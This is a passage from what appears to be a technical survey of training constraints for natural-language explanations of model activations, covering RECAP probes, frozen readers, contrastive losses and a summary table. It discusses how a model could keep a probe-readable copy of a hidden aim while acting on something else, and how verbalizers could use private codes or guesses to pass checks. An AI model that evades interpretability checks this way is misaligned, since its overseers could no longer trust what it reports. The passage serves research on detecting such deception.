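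In a model trained with RECAP, a probe detects false words in an explanation more reliably than the reconstruction score does. Dingeto tested this with an adversary that replaced a true word with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The reconstruction score fell by only 0.022, compared with 0.173 for a randomly chosen false word. The probe still separated true words from false ones with a score of 0.95. Without RECAP, the probe scored 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

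This protection has several limits:

- **It covers only the chosen content.** For the next 64 most common words, the probe did no better with RECAP than without it.
- **It wears off.** When Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.
- **The heads can find shortcuts.** With 512 words, a simple version reduced its training loss by predicting that every word was absent. Giving rare words more weight fixed this, but the cost rose to between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.
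- **The model may not use what it stores.** Changing the activation that held the chosen content barely affected the model's behaviour.

The last limit matters most for a hidden aim. Developers would have to know the aim to provide correct answers for the heads. Even then, the model could keep a copy of the aim that the heads can read while using something else to make its decisions.

### Readers that don't adapt

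Adding independent reconstructors to training is a natural extension of the reader-swap tests. Dingeto used independent reconstructors to audit finished NLAs, not to reward the verbalizer. The report on whether a writer is sincere or sarcastic, which is correct with probability $p$, suggests what such a reward would do. Give the reader that adapts a weight of $\alpha$, and one that always believes the report a weight of $1-\alpha$. With the same error reductions as before, the reward is

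$$r(p)=\alpha\,v(2p-1)^2+(1-\alpha)\,v(4p-3).$$

When $\alpha$ is below one half, this reward always rises with $p$, so any gain in accuracy increases it. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, the reward is lowest at $p=0.375$. A verbalizer that starts below that point can increase its reward by becoming less accurate, even though a fully accurate report would earn the most. A few independent readers may therefore not be enough if the adapting one still dominates. Random guesses would also be penalized, since the reward at $p=0.5$ is $-(1-\alpha)v$, while leaving the report out earns zero.

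Freezing the independent readers makes it harder for them to learn a private code, but also harder for them to use improvements in the explanations. Lek and colleagues measured how quickly a co-trained reconstructor adapts. During the first 200 updates of Flow-NLA on Qwen, the reconstructor's score rose by 38.8 units on the verbalizer's new explanations but by only 5.7 on the old ones. A frozen reconstructor also scored the new explanations higher (0.466 compared with 0.332), so some of the verbalizer's progress transferred. A decisive experiment would train NLAs that differ only in their share of frozen readers, then compare how often their specific claims are true.

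The frozen readers would need training texts with known meanings. Such texts exist for claims about a document, but not for most claims about a model's processing. Even a large number of readers could share the same mistaken conventions if they were all trained on the same summaries.

### Training against close alternatives

Denamganaï proposes adding a contrastive objective, which would reward an explanation for helping a reader pick a true account over false ones. Let $S(c,z)$ be the score a reader gives to account $c$ after reading explanation $z$. With a true account $c_0$, rivals $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and a required margin $\gamma$, a typical loss is

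$$\max\Big(0,\;\gamma-S(c_0,z)+\max_{k}S(c_k,z)\Big).$$

The loss is zero only if the true account beats its closest rival by at least $\gamma$. "A Korean event at an American university" would not separate Cornell from Loyola, so training would push the verbalizer to include the right name. This addresses the weakness that Denamganaï's lineups revealed, but the proposal was still untested as of October 2026.

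This constraint would work only if the reader keeps the ordinary meanings of words. A reader trained with the verbalizer can learn to undo a relabelling of the explanations while still reading the candidate accounts in ordinary English, which leaves the loss unchanged. The true accounts should also appear in several wordings, because the released reconstructors gained about 18% to 22% in the original lineups but showed no significant gain when the true account was paraphrased.

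The loss doesn't necessarily discourage guessing either. Suppose there is one rival, and the activation contains nothing that would separate it from the true account. An explanation that leaves the detail out has a loss of $\gamma$. If the verbalizer guesses, and the guess moves the reader's preference by $d\le\gamma$ in the right or wrong direction with equal probability, the average loss is

$$\tfrac12(\gamma-d)+\tfrac12(\gamma+d)=\gamma.$$

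The verbalizer would need an additional incentive to admit that it doesn't know.

The main difficulty with processing-level claims is obtaining true accounts. Denamganaï suggests creating different internal states for the same transcript, for example by adding the direction for one persona or another to the activations. A verbalizer that only recovered the text could not tell these states apart. Researchers would still have to confirm the induced state by an independent method, such as sampling the model's continuations, and check that the altered activations were not too unlike ordinary ones. This would test claims about states researchers know how to create, but a naturally learned aim might look different.

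| Constraint | What it penalizes or rules out | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start and fluency penalty | Gibberish and most wholesale relabellings | Explanations stay readable, but a false start still reached an FVE of 0.68 | Fluent false claims |
| Flow-NLA | Text that omits some information ordinary reconstruction ignores | Unsupported or contradicted claims fell by 9 to 17 points | Most claims remain unsupported, and relabellings can score equally well |
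| Factuality supervision | False claims that a judge can check | Accuracy rose after 50 rounds | Vague text, and no check on the model's processing |
| Matching names and numbers | Details absent from the text | Matches rose from 12% to 42% at a steady FVE | False statements that contain the right names |
| Grounding reward | In principle, claims the reconstructor ignores | No clear change in the share of grounded claims | Repackaged sentences and private codes |
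| Moving activations towards reconstructions | Differences between the two vectors | Readable facts disappeared | A high score for an activation that holds less |
| RECAP | Loss of chosen facts from the activation | Nearly complete success in template stories, 44–46% true words on Pythia-160M | Other content, guesses, and facts the model stores but doesn't use |
| Independent readers during training | Codes that those readers don't share | Reader-swap audits, but no decisive training experiment | Shared conventions, and no known answers for most processing claims |
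| Contrastive training | Text that doesn't separate true accounts from close rivals | A proposal without a training test | Reliance on wording, co-adapted readers, and guesses |
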